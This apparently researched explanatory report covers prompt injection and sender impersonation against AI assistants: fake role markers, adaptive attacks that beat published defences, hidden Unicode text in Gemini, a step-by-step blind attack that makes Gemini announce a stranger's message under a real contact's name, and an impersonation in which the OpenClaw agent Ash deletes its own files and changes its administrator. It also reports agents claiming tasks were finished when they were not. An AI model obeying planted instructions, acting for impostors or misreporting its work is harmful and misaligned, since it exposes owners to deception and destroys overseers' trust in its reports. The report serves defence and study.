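The researchers suggest an explanation using a mathematical construction of a network with an adjustable value, η, that sets how much a fake marker counts when the network looks for the start of a message. At η = 0 it counts only real markers, and at η = 1 it treats real and fake markers alike. In a conversation without fake markers, every value of η gives exactly the same role scores, so training on such conversations can't favour the safe setting (η = 0) over the unsafe one (η = 1). The researchers prove only that nothing in the data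 rules out the unsafe setting, not that training will lead to it.

Qwen3.5-27B, a full-size open model from Alibaba, behaved similarly. Before extra training, it gave the wrong source every time for both kinds of attack, misleading content and fake markers. After training on misleading content, it was always right about new attacks of that kind but still always wrong about fake markers that imitated Qwen's own format. It was right about other fake markers 36.2% of the time. Training on fake markers instead made it always right about new fake markers but no better on misleading content.

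Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may resist the attacks in their study if vendors train on both kinds. But they doubt that more examples will make a model rely only on the real markers, since it may just learn to avoid the imitations it has seen. Ye and colleagues make the related objection that a model that learns to distrust anything resembling an attack will also distrust honest requests from its user that look similar.

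Other researchers have tried changing the model's architecture, for example by attaching a role signal to every token, leaving gaps between messages or feeding each role in as a separate stream. According to Edelman and colleagues, these designs have improved resistance to prompt injection, but nobody has reported testing them against fake special tokens.

### Checking the role from outside

Role errors are easier to catch than most model errors because the software already has the correct role for each piece of text. If it can also detect which role the model has assigned, it can raise an alarm when the two differ.

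The simplest way to check whether a model has mistaken a stranger's text for its user's is to ask it. Edelman and colleagues had the user quote a passage and ask the model whether the user had sent it. With two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, this caught every spoofed message in a test of 1,000 conversations and raised no false alarms on 1,000 clean ones. When the researchers added a sentence to the injected text telling the model to attribute everything to a tool, detection fell to zero for Gemma and 25% for Qwen. Asking also takes extra computation each time, which makes it impractical for constant use.

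Role probes did better because they read the model's activations rather than relying on its answers. Edelman and colleagues changed the training method that Ye and colleagues had used. They built whole conversations with the correct markers and filled the messages with random tokens, so that the probe couldn't learn from style or meaning. To check a tool result, the software runs the probe on every token and uses the highest score for "not from a tool", so an attacker can't hide a fake user message by surrounding it with harmless text.

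On both models, the probes could catch more than 99% of the injected test cases without a false alarm on any of the 2,156 clean conversations. They also beat probes trained on actual injections, even though their own training data contained no injections or coherent conversations. Even if the clean conversations were a random sample of normal use, the true false-alarm rate could still be about one in 700, so a heavily used assistant might occasionally raise a false alarm.

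The test has two larger gaps. The probes detect only role spoofing, so an injection that persuades the model without imitating the user will get past them. The researchers also didn't test the probes against an attacker who adjusts the text until they stop responding. The sentence that defeated the direct question had no effect on the probes, but it was meant to change the model's answer, which a probe doesn't use. People who run OpenClaw could add a probe to an open model on their own machine, but not to a commercial model that they reach over the internet.

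### Correct roles would not be enough

Suppose a model never confused a tool result with a user message. The owner's partner texts, "Put the boiler on, I'm nearly home," and an unknown number sends the same words. Both texts arrive through the notification tool, and the model correctly labels both as tool output. But the roles described above have no standard field for who sent a message or how far the owner trusts that person. If a sender's name appears, it is more text inside the tool result.

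Under a strict instruction hierarchy, the assistant would obey neither message. That would block the stranger, but many owners might want the assistant to act on some texts from other people. An owner could allow this by saying, "If my partner texts about the heating, do what the message asks." The user has now authorised an instruction in a tool result, and the model has to decide which tool results qualify. The hierarchy doesn't help with that decision because it ranks all tool results equally.

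A spoofing detector wouldn't help either. A stranger who pretends to be the partner isn't pretending to be the user, so the probe would correctly classify the text as coming from a tool. Ye and colleagues suggest that vendors could investigate new roles for other purposes, and a "trusted contact" role is conceivable, but the model would again have to follow the marker rather than the style of the text. The alternative is for the surrounding software to record where each message came from, outside the model's text. Neither team ran an experiment with two senders of different standing, but the problem follows from the format itself.

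### Filters and attackers who adapt

Many products also use text classifiers like the ones Google added to Gemini. A classifier is easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change. But it judges whether text resembles an attack, and harmless messages can also contain instructions. For example, a plumber might write "please switch the boiler off before I arrive", which requests the kind of action a filter should notice. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test set for injection detectors, treats blocking harmless text as an established and measurable fault in them.

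Developers usually test classifiers and trained models on a fixed collection of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that an owner learns very little from such tests, because a real attacker can change the text after each failure. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's own rules). In their main automated method, a language model proposed many versions of an attack, the test software scored them, and the next round started from the best ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

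Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to have failure rates near zero. The failure rate of Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% on fixed attacks to 96% on adaptive ones. For two defences that use extra text to keep the model focused on the owner's request, the rate rose from as low as 1% to over 95%. Of the four classifiers tested, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks and the fourth let through 71%. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in each scenario.

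Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously hostile. One presented deleting a file as a routine step that company policy required when someone rescheduled a meeting. A filter strict enough to block this text would also block much ordinary office mail.

Other adaptive tests had similar results. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets through nine defence set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail used ordinary code to check the model's output, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That result probably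 won't transfer directly to a smart home, because code can search a reply for a known secret, but a command to turn on the boiler contains no forbidden string to search for.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers considerable advantages. The automated search had access to each classifier's confidence score, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power. Someone who texts a stranger gets no score and may never learn whether the attack worked. But an attacker can buy the same phone, set up the same assistant and test attacks on it in private. Yair found a way around Google's fixes through this kind of testing.

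### When the stranger is a television

Smart speakers and home cameras have a similar problem even when no text message is involved. Their microphones pick up the television, a phone call in the next room and the owner's commands. If the software transcribes all of it as the user's speech, the role marker will be technically correct but won't show who was speaking, or to whom.

*PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a small benchmark for this problem, not an installable filter as its name might suggest. The researchers acted out scenes in a home, including people talking to one another, commands from a television and a fall that looked much like a yoga pose. They scored 17 video clips, 14 in which the assistant should have taken no action and three in which it should have acted.

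Zhang and colleagues didn't run real detectors, but they worked out from the scripts that simple ones, such as one that listens for a wake word, would have acted in all 17 cases. By contrast, eight of the nine AI model set-ups carried out none of the three required actions, and the ninth carried out only one. All nine missed the real fall. Most made few unsafe decisions, but adding an automatic transcript to the video raised the number of unsafe actions to four out of 14.

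An assistant that never acted would have scored 82% on this benchmark, so the researchers count unsafe actions and missed commands separately. Their highest figure, 94.1%, is for a system nobody has built, one that always chooses correctly between the simple detector and the AI model. The study used only three genuine commands and fairly small open models, so its results can't show how a current commercial assistant would behave. They do show that a defence can look safe by doing nothing, which attack success rates alone don't reveal.

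### The case for layers

Developers who use filters don't generally claim that the filters are unbeatable. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even Nasr and colleagues see some value in classifiers, because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Google credited classifiers with mitigating Yair's attacks.

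The most detailed public figures are in Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic tested the model with and without added safeguards. The results below are for Opus 5 with extended thinking.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
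| Operating a computer through the screen | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0% of attempts, 0 of 129 scenarios |

In the first two settings, the safeguards are probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. For browsing, Anthropic adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack then has to beat both layers, because the probes check what comes in and the classifier checks what goes out. The clearest evidence for this comes from the older Opus 4.8, where attacks succeeded in 81 of the 129 browsing scenarios without safeguards and in one with them.

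Models have also improved without added safeguards. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen, an attacker with 200 attempts could succeed in 78.6% of cases without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so Anthropic probably used as many scenarios as it did for Opus 5, which failed only one. Resistance also varies widely between models. On a separate benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic reports that an attack within 15 attempts has a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 and a 20.0% chance against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

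Opus 5 does well here and badly in the role-spoofing study, but the tests differ in several ways. Edelman and colleagues used fake markers in text that the software hadn't escaped, and many of their tasks were ones that the model would willingly do for its user. Anthropic's coding attacker had practised on earlier models before its methods were tried on Opus 5. That falls short of the standard set by Nasr and colleagues, who design each attack for the specific defence it targets. Anthropic's products also run probes that Edelman and colleagues presumably didn't face. A fair test would run the role-spoofing attacks against the complete product, but neither team reports one.

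None of Anthropic's three settings involves phone notifications or household devices. VentureBeat compared safety documents as of May 2026 and found no published prompt injection evaluation for Google's Gemini 3 models. It found only one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that one used known attacks.

Even so, filters are useful, within limits. A defence that stops 99 out of 100 attacks protects most people from someone who sends the same text to thousands of phones, and repeated attempts give the vendor a chance to notice. It does less for a person whose former partner has weeks to practise on an identical phone. Combining filters also helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in 100 only if their mistakes are unrelated, and an adaptive attacker searches for text that both will miss. Nasr and colleagues found that combining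 several guardrails didn't stop their attacks.

Checking outgoing actions helps most when an action is suspicious in itself, such as sending a password file to an unknown server. But many household commands are ordinary actions, such as turning on the boiler at five o'clock. The tool call is the same whether the owner or a stranger asked for it, so a classifier that checks only the call has no basis for flagging it.

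## How can a stranger's message seem to come from someone the user knows?

An attacker who wants a door unlocked can fool the owner instead of the assistant. Suppose the owner hears "Your sister has forgotten her key, can you unlock the side door?" and tells the assistant to go ahead. The command comes from the owner, so a defence that looks for planted commands would not stop it.

A message that seems to come from the user's sister might be from someone who forged her number, took over her account, copied her display name or imitated her voice. Hidden text might also have changed what the assistant read, or the assistant might have attached her name to words she never sent. These problems occur at different points between the sender and the user, so a check that catches one often misses another.

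### Forged numbers and addresses

When a call or text arrives, the phone looks up the incoming number in the owner's address book and shows the matching name and photo. An attacker who forges the number of the owner's sister therefore doesn't need to know how the owner has saved her, because the phone displays her saved name and photo automatically.

American phone companies authenticate calls with a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which the US communications regulator, the FCC, describes in its proposed rules, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). The company that puts a call onto the network attaches a signed record with its own name, the caller's number and a grade of A, B or C. The company at the other end checks the signature. According to Bird's *What is STIR/SHAKEN, and what are attestation levels A, B and C?*, an A means the signing company can vouch for both the caller and the caller's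 right to use the number. B covers only the caller, and C covers neither.

Even an A grade is only as reliable as the signing company's checks, and each company chooses its own method. The FCC proposed stricter standards in May 2026 to make the grades more trustworthy. The system also works only on internet-based phone networks, so a call that crosses older equipment may arrive without a usable signature. Some phones show a "Verified" mark, but Telnyx, a telecoms company, says this varies by device and carrier.

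Carriers can sign calls with STIR/SHAKEN, but ordinary text messages have no equivalent signature that the owner's phone can check. Some bulk-messaging services have let customers choose the sender that appears on a text. Because phones group texts by sender, a forged message can appear in the same thread as real ones from the owner's sister. Mobile networks block some forged texts, but the owner can't tell whether a text that arrived went through a filter.

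Email has a stronger check, called DMARC, on the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes it as a way for a domain's owner to let receiving mail systems validate use of the domain and to tell them how to handle mail that fails. To pass, a message must come from a server approved for a domain or carry a domain's valid signature, and that domain must match the one in the visible "From" address. The IETF issued a revised version in May 2026, as *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports, but the basic test is the same.

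DMARC protects only the exact domain, so it doesn't stop lookalike domains, according to *RFC 9989 explained*, a guide from the email-security vendor Suped. A pass also doesn't mean that the sender is honest. Microsoft (2026) described a large phishing campaign sent through a legitimate email-marketing platform, whose good reputation and working authentication could make the messages look more like normal marketing.

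### Real accounts and copied names

If an attacker takes over the sister's own account, sender authentication helps the attacker, because the messages do come from the right account. They also appear with her photo, below the whole earlier conversation. The attacker may have talked her into reading out a login code, persuaded her phone company to move her number to a new SIM card, or picked up her unlocked phone.

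Encrypted messengers such as Signal and WhatsApp offer a further check called key verification. Each person's app holds cryptographic keys, and two people can compare a code derived from those keys, ideally face to face. If the codes match, nobody has substituted a different key. The app can also show a notice if a contact's key later changes, which may happen when an attacker registers the account on another phone. But the key also changes when the sister buys a new phone, so people can easily assume the change is innocent. And if the attacker is using her existing phone, the key doesn't change.

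Copying a name takes much less effort. Most chat services let people choose their own display name and photo, so a stranger can create a new account that looks like the sister's. An owner who opens the chat may notice the missing history or an unfamiliar number, but a spoken announcement that gives only the display name includes neither clue. Email has the same weakness, and the IETF lists display-name attacks among DMARC's security considerations. One of the AI agents that Shapira and colleagues tested also accepted a copied display name in a new channel as proof that it was talking to its owner.

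### A familiar voice on a call

Voice-cloning software can imitate a person from a recording, and many people have posted recordings of themselves online. A caller who combines a cloned voice with a forged number gives the owner two signs that seem to confirm each other. STIR/SHAKEN might reveal that the number is forged, but it doesn't check the voice.

Gemini's Phone app can't answer calls, so a cloned voice is mostly a way to deceive the owner directly. An assistant becomes involved when software turns the call into text, as in a voicemail transcript. The transcript omits any odd pauses or flat intonation that might have made the owner suspicious. If a forged number causes the phone to label the transcript with the name of the owner's sister, the assistant has no voice to check against that name.

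### Characters that only the assistant reads

A message can also look different to the owner and the assistant. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a block of "tag characters" that mirror ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. Most fonts don't display them, but a language model may read them as normal text. Security researchers call hiding text this way ASCII smuggling.

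In 2025 the security company FireTail reported that hidden text in a calendar invitation could change what Gemini told the user about the meeting. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, the researcher who found this, describes an invitation with the visible title "Meeting." Gemini read the title out as "Meeting. It is optional." In a more serious test, hidden text changed the description, link and organiser that Gemini reported, and Gemini named Barack Obama as the organiser. The user didn't have to accept the invitation first.

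The hidden text in the organiser test also included an instruction to leave out a particular email address and give another one. This suggests that Gemini received the true organiser's details and omitted them from its answer because of that instruction. If so, better authentication of the organiser wouldn't have helped, since Gemini already had the correct information.

Google declined to treat this as a security bug. In BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, FireTail quotes Google's reply that the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person) and that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) interprets the reply as placing responsibility on the user.

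Google is right that someone still has to believe the false organiser and act on it, and that a fix wouldn't prevent lies in visible text. But users can't guard against text they can't see. Asking Gemini who called the meeting is a sensible check, and the hidden text corrupts the answer. A fix also looks fairly easy. Microsoft recommends removing tag characters from email before an AI system reads it. The only routine exception it found was the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters.

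According to BGR, the trick also worked on DeepSeek and Grok but not on ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. In a January follow-up, *Peek a Boo 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), FireTail hid text inside an emoji instead. Gemini read it, and so did Grok on a second attempt, while DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's assistant resisted. DeepSeek's different results suggest that a defence against one kind of invisible text may not work against another.

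Criminals use tag characters, though the best-documented case didn't involve assistants. Microsoft counted roughly 21,000 emails containing them on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. Its researchers found no hidden instructions in the sample they examined. The senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognise them. The campaign used the characters for about three months, and other layers of Microsoft's protection flagged over 99% of the messages. The case shows that attackers can send this kind of text in bulk, but not that anyone has used it to deceive an assistant about who sent a message.

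Hidden text can also work without special characters. Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) describes an email whose concealed text caused Gemini's summary to include a warning that someone had compromised the reader's Gmail password, along with a phone number to call. The attacker relied on the reader's trust in Gemini rather than in a friend.

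### When the assistant supplies the name

In all the cases so far except the hidden text, an attacker has to imitate the contact or take over something that belongs to them. Research by Or Yair for SafeBreach, published on 3 June 2026, described an attack that requires neither. He sent ordinary messages to an Android phone and got Gemini to announce that they came from someone else, without using that person's number or account.

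Yair got in through the tool that reads notifications aloud. Chat apps, text messages and workplace apps such as Slack all put their messages into the same notification list, so an attacker can use whichever one will reach the victim. Yair calls the resulting attack surface "effectively infinite". The tool is part of Gemini's Utilities feature, which The Hacker News says isn't available on iPhones or the web, so this route existed only on Android.

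A notification suits this attack better than a calendar entry because people expect notifications, unlike event titles, to contain requests from people they know. In one demonstration, the attacker knew the name of the victim's manager and sent a WhatsApp message with planted instructions. Gemini then announced one WhatsApp message, supposedly from the manager, asking the victim to upload research documents to a Google Drive folder. The attack only required Gemini to speak, not to control any device.

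The second version was blind, meaning that the attacker didn't know any of the victim's contacts:

1. Several real messages are waiting on the phone, perhaps from the owner's sister and a colleague. The attacker's message joins them.
2. The owner asks Gemini to read the notifications, and the tool returns them together.
3. The planted text directs Gemini to find the first genuine name in the queue and present the attacker's message as coming from that person.
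4. Gemini announces the false message under the sister's name.

The only information the attacker lacked was the name of someone the owner knows, and the owner's phone supplied it. The model can attach that name to the attacker's text because both are in its context when it writes the announcement. Role markers don't separate the senders, because all the notifications are in one tool result.

Yair argues that an attacker could send the blind version to millions of people without researching any of them. His reasoning is sound, but he demonstrated the attack on video and gives no success rates, so its reliability across many phones is unknown. The attack would also have two limits he doesn't discuss. It needs another waiting message with a usable name on it, and the request has to be plausible from almost anyone because the attacker can't choose whose name Gemini will pick. "Please look at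 this document" would work from most contacts, but a request to unlock the side door would seem strange from someone like a dentist.

Replies are also a problem for the attacker. If the owner answers the false message and Gemini sends the answer to the sister's real conversation, she will wonder what it means. The attacker does better with a request the owner can carry out without replying, such as uploading a file, calling a number or opening a door. The upload in Yair's demonstration is one example.

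Google's classifier update of November 2025 covered these attacks too. According to The Hacker News, the update runs on Google's servers, so owners had nothing to install. An owner who doesn't want to rely on it can disconnect Utilities or withdraw the Google app's permission to read notifications, but then can't hear messages in the car.

Neither Google nor SafeBreach describes a change that would stop the model from writing the sender's name itself, such as having ordinary code read the name from the notification and announce it separately. Google also removes suspicious links, but that wouldn't always help, because a request to unlock a door contains no link and a request to use a shared folder might contain a legitimate one.

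In *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages*, Moon (October 2026) reported that Google would also have Gemini warn people about scams. These warnings could help with forged and hijacked messages. They could help with an invented attribution only if Gemini flags the attacker's original text before reading out an altered version.

### Why a driver can't check

A user holding the phone can check the notification list and see, for example, that their sister wrote about dinner and an unknown number sent something odd. SafeBreach points out that people who can do this have little reason to ask for their messages to be read aloud. Those who do ask are often driving, so the attack tends to reach people when they can't look at the screen.

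Speech also removes most of the clues about who sent a message. On a screen, each message has its own box, app icon and history, but Gemini reads every message, real or false, in the same voice. The wording doesn't help much either, because Gemini summarises long messages, so the owner is used to hearing friends' messages in words that aren't theirs.

If the driver asked Gemini, "Did my sister really send that?", it would normally answer from the same context, which still contains the planted text and now also contains Gemini's own announcement. Yair doesn't report trying this. If Gemini reread the notification list, it might give the right answer, but it would also bring the attacker's message back into the context.

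### What the existing checks prove

A sender check can only help an assistant if the assistant receives the result along with the message. An Android messaging notification can include the sender's name, the text and a link to an address-book entry, but it has no standard field for the result of an authentication check. Google hasn't published exactly what its notification tool passes to the model.

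| How the false sender arises | Existing check | What a pass shows | What remains unproven | Does the result reach the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged number on a text | Filtering by mobile networks | Very little, since filters miss some | That the text came from that number | No, there is no signed result to pass on |
| Forged caller ID | STIR/SHAKEN | At grade A, the phone company vouches for the caller's right to use the number | Who is speaking | Some phones show a mark, but Gemini doesn't answer calls |
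| Forged email address | DMARC | The message has valid authentication for the domain in the address | Which person wrote it, and whether the domain is a lookalike | The mail system has the result; Google hasn't published whether Gemini's mail tool passes it on |
| Hijacked account | Key verification | The message came from a device with the expected key | Who is using the device | No, it stays in the messenger |
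| Copied name or photo | Comparing the number, account or key | This is the same account as before | Who is using the account | Often lost, because the notification shows the chosen name |
| Hidden characters | None for the sender; software can strip the characters | The visible and machine-readable text agree | Whether the visible text is true | Stripping works only if it happens before the model reads the text |
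| Cloned voice | No check in general use; STIR/SHAKEN covers the number only | Nothing about the voice | Whether the speaker is the contact | No, and a transcript drops the voice too |
| Invented attribution | None; sender checks run before the assistant writes its answer | The real messages may all be genuine | Whether the announcement matches any of them | No check result covers the announcement |

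### One request by three routes

Suppose Gemini tells a user who is driving that their sister has forgotten her key and wants the side door unlocked. The user would hear the same words whether someone had forged the sister's number, hijacked her account or made Gemini invent the message.

A forged text appears as a real message in the sister's thread, so the user won't detect it by parking the car and looking at the phone. Replying or calling her will probably expose it, because both go to her actual number and she will say that she never asked.

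If an attacker hijacks a contact's WhatsApp account, the attacker's messages come from her real account and appear in her usual thread. Any reply goes to the attacker, who can confirm the story. The app may show that her security key has changed, but only if the attacker registered the account on another device, and the assistant is unlikely to mention the change when it reads the message aloud. An ordinary phone call would usually show whether she sent the message. If the attacker has also taken over her phone number, though, the attacker will receive the call and might answer in a cloned voice. The user would then need another way to check, such as calling someone who is with her or asking a question that only she could answer.

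The owner can detect an invented attribution by glancing at the phone, because the sister's thread contains no such message. Checking her number, email address or encryption key doesn't help, since neither she nor her accounts were involved. Software could make the same comparison without the owner by matching each announced message against the notification it supposedly came from. It would have to compare the content as well as the name, because in the blind version the name is real and the sister does have a message waiting.

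Calling the sister is therefore the best single check, unless her number has been stolen, and a driver can do it by voice. But people wouldn't phone a relative to confirm a text without already having some doubt about it.

### How far do people trust a summary?

SafeBreach predicts that a driver is "highly likely to comply" with a false message that Gemini reads out, but Yair didn't test this on anyone. Studies of trust in AI summaries give the prediction only indirect support because they were done in quite different settings.

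The most relevant finding comes from *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment that gave people both AI summaries and reviews by other users. Participants said they preferred the reviews, and sided with them when the two conflicted. Yet the AI summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as participants ranked it as such. Their existing scepticism of AI didn't fully protect them, because they hadn't noticed how much the summary had shaped their judgement. A warning that Gemini can make mistakes might fail for the same reason.

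Some people say they would trust an AI system's output without checking it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 participants briefly used an AI system that summarises research literature. When asked how far they trusted its summaries without additional human checking, 22 gave a high rating, 19 a low one and 22 a neutral one. These were stated attitudes, and people might check more or less carefully when making a real decision.

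Trust also varies with the person and the task. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that summaries stressing the harms of an issue had more effect on people who trusted AI more. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) gave 15 people a chatbot for security tasks and secretly made some of its advice wrong. People's trust in the chatbot was related to their familiarity with the task and confidence in their own judgement. The study was too small to show how common such reliance on a chatbot is.

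A driver hearing messages has less to go on than the people who could compare an AI summary with reviews. These studies also measured trust in AI, whereas someone who unlocks the door for their sister is mainly trusting the sister. A person could consider Gemini unreliable on medicine, politics and restaurants and still never suspect that it had misidentified the sender of a text.

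## How does an assistant decide who may give it orders?

An impostor can also deceive the assistant itself. If a stranger passes for the owner, the assistant will treat any request they type as an order, so they don't need to hide instructions in a calendar title or fool anyone in the house.

Shapira and colleagues documented an attempt to impersonate an agent's owner in February 2026, during their two-week study of OpenClaw agents. The agent, called Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and took Discord messages and email from its owner, Chris, and from other people. A researcher who wasn't the owner kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Every Discord account has a permanent user ID, and Ash refused again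 because the ID was still the researcher's.

Next, the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. In that channel, Ash could not access the earlier conversation or its warnings about this person. It accepted the researcher as Chris, mainly because of the display name and the tone of the messages, and began responding to privileged requests.

The user ID was presumably available in the new channel too, but Ash had nothing there to compare it with. In the old channel, Ash could see the same ID under two different names. Both times, the model made the judgement using whatever was in its context.

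### How far the impostor got

The case summary says that Ash complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and change the administrator. The details support some of these claims better than others. The screenshot caption, for example, says only that Ash "begins preparing" a shutdown.

The damage to the files was probably the most serious. The impostor told Ash to delete the text files that held its memory, persona, tool settings and records of people, and the researchers describe the result as wiping its accumulated state. According to another caption, Ash modified the files and committed the changes. Committing usually means saving a new version in a system that keeps the old ones, so Chris may have been able to recover the originals.

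The impostor added instructions to Ash's context that changed whom the model treated as its administrator. The researchers don't describe any change to the permissions on the virtual machine itself, where Chris presumably kept control. In several other cases in the study, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they hadn't, so Ash's own account of what it did would be weak evidence.

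One success shows that the attack is possible but is little evidence of how often it works. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before someone found the gap between channels, and the team didn't record every failed attempt. Shapira and colleagues call their experiments simple and not robust. The trick worked on Ash again after the two weeks were over. Shapira posed as Chris and reported an invented emergency involving an invented man, and Ash emailed its contacts to denounce the man. Nobody reports trying the same thing on the study's other agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

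A broader test suggests that impersonation gets easier when the impostor can hold a conversation. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) put 14 models in charge of a simulated support desk with tools for verifying customers, issuing refunds and changing account details. In one task, a caller claimed that a manager had authorised a change of email address. In another, a VIP in a hurry wanted a refund without an identity check. The agents sometimes didn't use the tools they had for verifying the caller. They failed 4.0% of the time when they handled the case without an active user, and 16.9% of the time when a simulated customer talked to them over several turns. These figures are rough because there were only three tasks, one of them with an honest customer, and the two settings differed in more than the conversation.

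### OpenClaw's gate

Shapira and colleagues deliberately let non-owners talk to their agents. In an ordinary installation, OpenClaw checks the sender in code before the model receives the message. OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* lists four policies for direct messages. "Open" accepts anyone, and "disabled" ignores everyone. "Allowlist" accepts only people on an allowlist, a list of senders whose messages the assistant may treat as commands. "Pairing", the default on most channels, also lets strangers ask for access.

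Under pairing, an unknown sender gets an eight-character code, and OpenClaw doesn't process their message until the owner approves the request. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, the code expires after an hour, and each channel account can have at most three pending requests.

How well pairing confirms a sender's identity depends on what the owner does with the code. If the owner's sister reads her code aloud in person, the owner learns that the account requesting access is hers. An owner who just clicks "Approve" on a request under the sister's name is relying on a display name. The approval screen also shows the sender's ID, but few people have memorized their sister's Telegram ID.

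OpenClaw separates permission to chat from the role of "command owner", who can change the configuration, restart the Gateway and approve commands. If no command owner exists yet when the owner approves somebody from the command line, OpenClaw automatically gives that person the role. Someone testing pairing with a friend's phone during setup could therefore make the friend command owner by accident. The graphical interface instead offers the promotion as a checkbox.

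In group chats, the owner can restrict which groups the agent accepts, which members can trigger it, and whether they have to mention it by name. OpenClaw advises owners to decide based on who is in the group, so a family group can reasonably let every member give orders, while a room that strangers can join needs a list of approved members. A few workplace channels are looser by default, such as ClickClack, where OpenClaw says anyone in the workspace can use the agent.

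### Whose text gets through

These rules control who can trigger the agent. A separate setting, context visibility, controls whose text the model sees once someone has triggered the agent. By default, it allows all text, including quoted messages, thread history and details of forwarded messages.

Suppose a stranger posts in a neighbourhood group where only the owner can trigger the agent. The post alone does not trigger it, but if the owner replies to the post and asks the agent what it means, the stranger's words enter the context along with the owner's request. The owner can limit this added text to messages from approved senders, or to those messages plus the one being quoted. If someone reports that text from unapproved senders can reach the model, OpenClaw treats the report as a suggestion for tighter settings. It counts the problem as a vulnerability only if the reporter shows that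 something crossed a security boundary.

Messages from different approved people can also end up in the same context. OpenClaw puts all direct messages into a single session by default, so the owner can start a conversation on WhatsApp and continue it on Telegram. If the owner has also approved a lodger, the lodger's messages join the same session and may still be in the model's context when the owner next asks for something. The "per-channel-peer" setting gives each sender a separate session on each channel, and OpenClaw's audit command recommends it when several people send direct messages.

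### Allowlists that matched names

OpenClaw's *Security and access control* tells owners that on channels with pairing, a stranger "never reaches the model". This is true only if the code correctly identifies strangers, which it repeatedly failed to do in 2026.

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) classified 470 security advisories filed between late January and mid-April. They closely examined 35 about chat connections and found that in 13, the code compared the allowlist with a name that the sender could change. By April the number of chat connection advisories had grown to 119, so 13 is probably an undercount.

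Nextcloud Talk, a self-hosted chat service, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name. OpenClaw checked the allowlist for the user's ID and, if it found no match, for their display name. If the owner had listed "alice", meaning the account with that ID, any user could gain access by changing their display name to "alice". Telegram usernames created a similar flaw, because people can give them up and others can then claim them. If a trusted friend gave up a username, whoever took it next would get the friend's access, possibly without knowing it.

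The developers had meant names to work. One of their automated tests for Telegram checked that a username on the list let its holder in, and it passed. The fix removed the name comparison and reversed the test's expected result. OpenClaw also added a repair tool that looks up the usernames in an existing Telegram list and replaces them with numeric IDs, because otherwise the fix would have locked out people owners had approved.

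Suwansathit and colleagues say the flaws recurred because developers wrote each of OpenClaw's 15 chat adapters separately, each with its own rule for which field identified a sender. They argue that one shared function for checking identity would have prevented all 13 flaws.

Two later advisories support this diagnosis. The US government's vulnerability database, NVD (2026), describes a Discord flaw in which an attacker could copy a name on the allowlist and gain access intended for someone else. Discord had already appeared among the 13, so either the earlier fix missed part of the code or the mistake came back. OSV's *Slack allowFrom could bind to mutable display names* (2026) describes the same flaw on Slack. VulnCheck's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Discord Display Names in allowFrom* scores the Discord flaw 8.6 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and the Slack flaw has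 the same score. The attacker needs only an ordinary account, and the owner doesn't have to click anything.

### Permission that spread

Other flaws let a permission reach further than the owner intended. GitLab's security database describes one that affected OpenClaw in iMessage groups. When the owner set an allowlist for a group, OpenClaw also took orders there from anyone approved for direct messages, even if they weren't on the list. Vulners' *OpenClaw DM pairing-store identities could satisfy group allowlist authorization* describes the fault without limiting it to iMessage, so other channels may have had it too.

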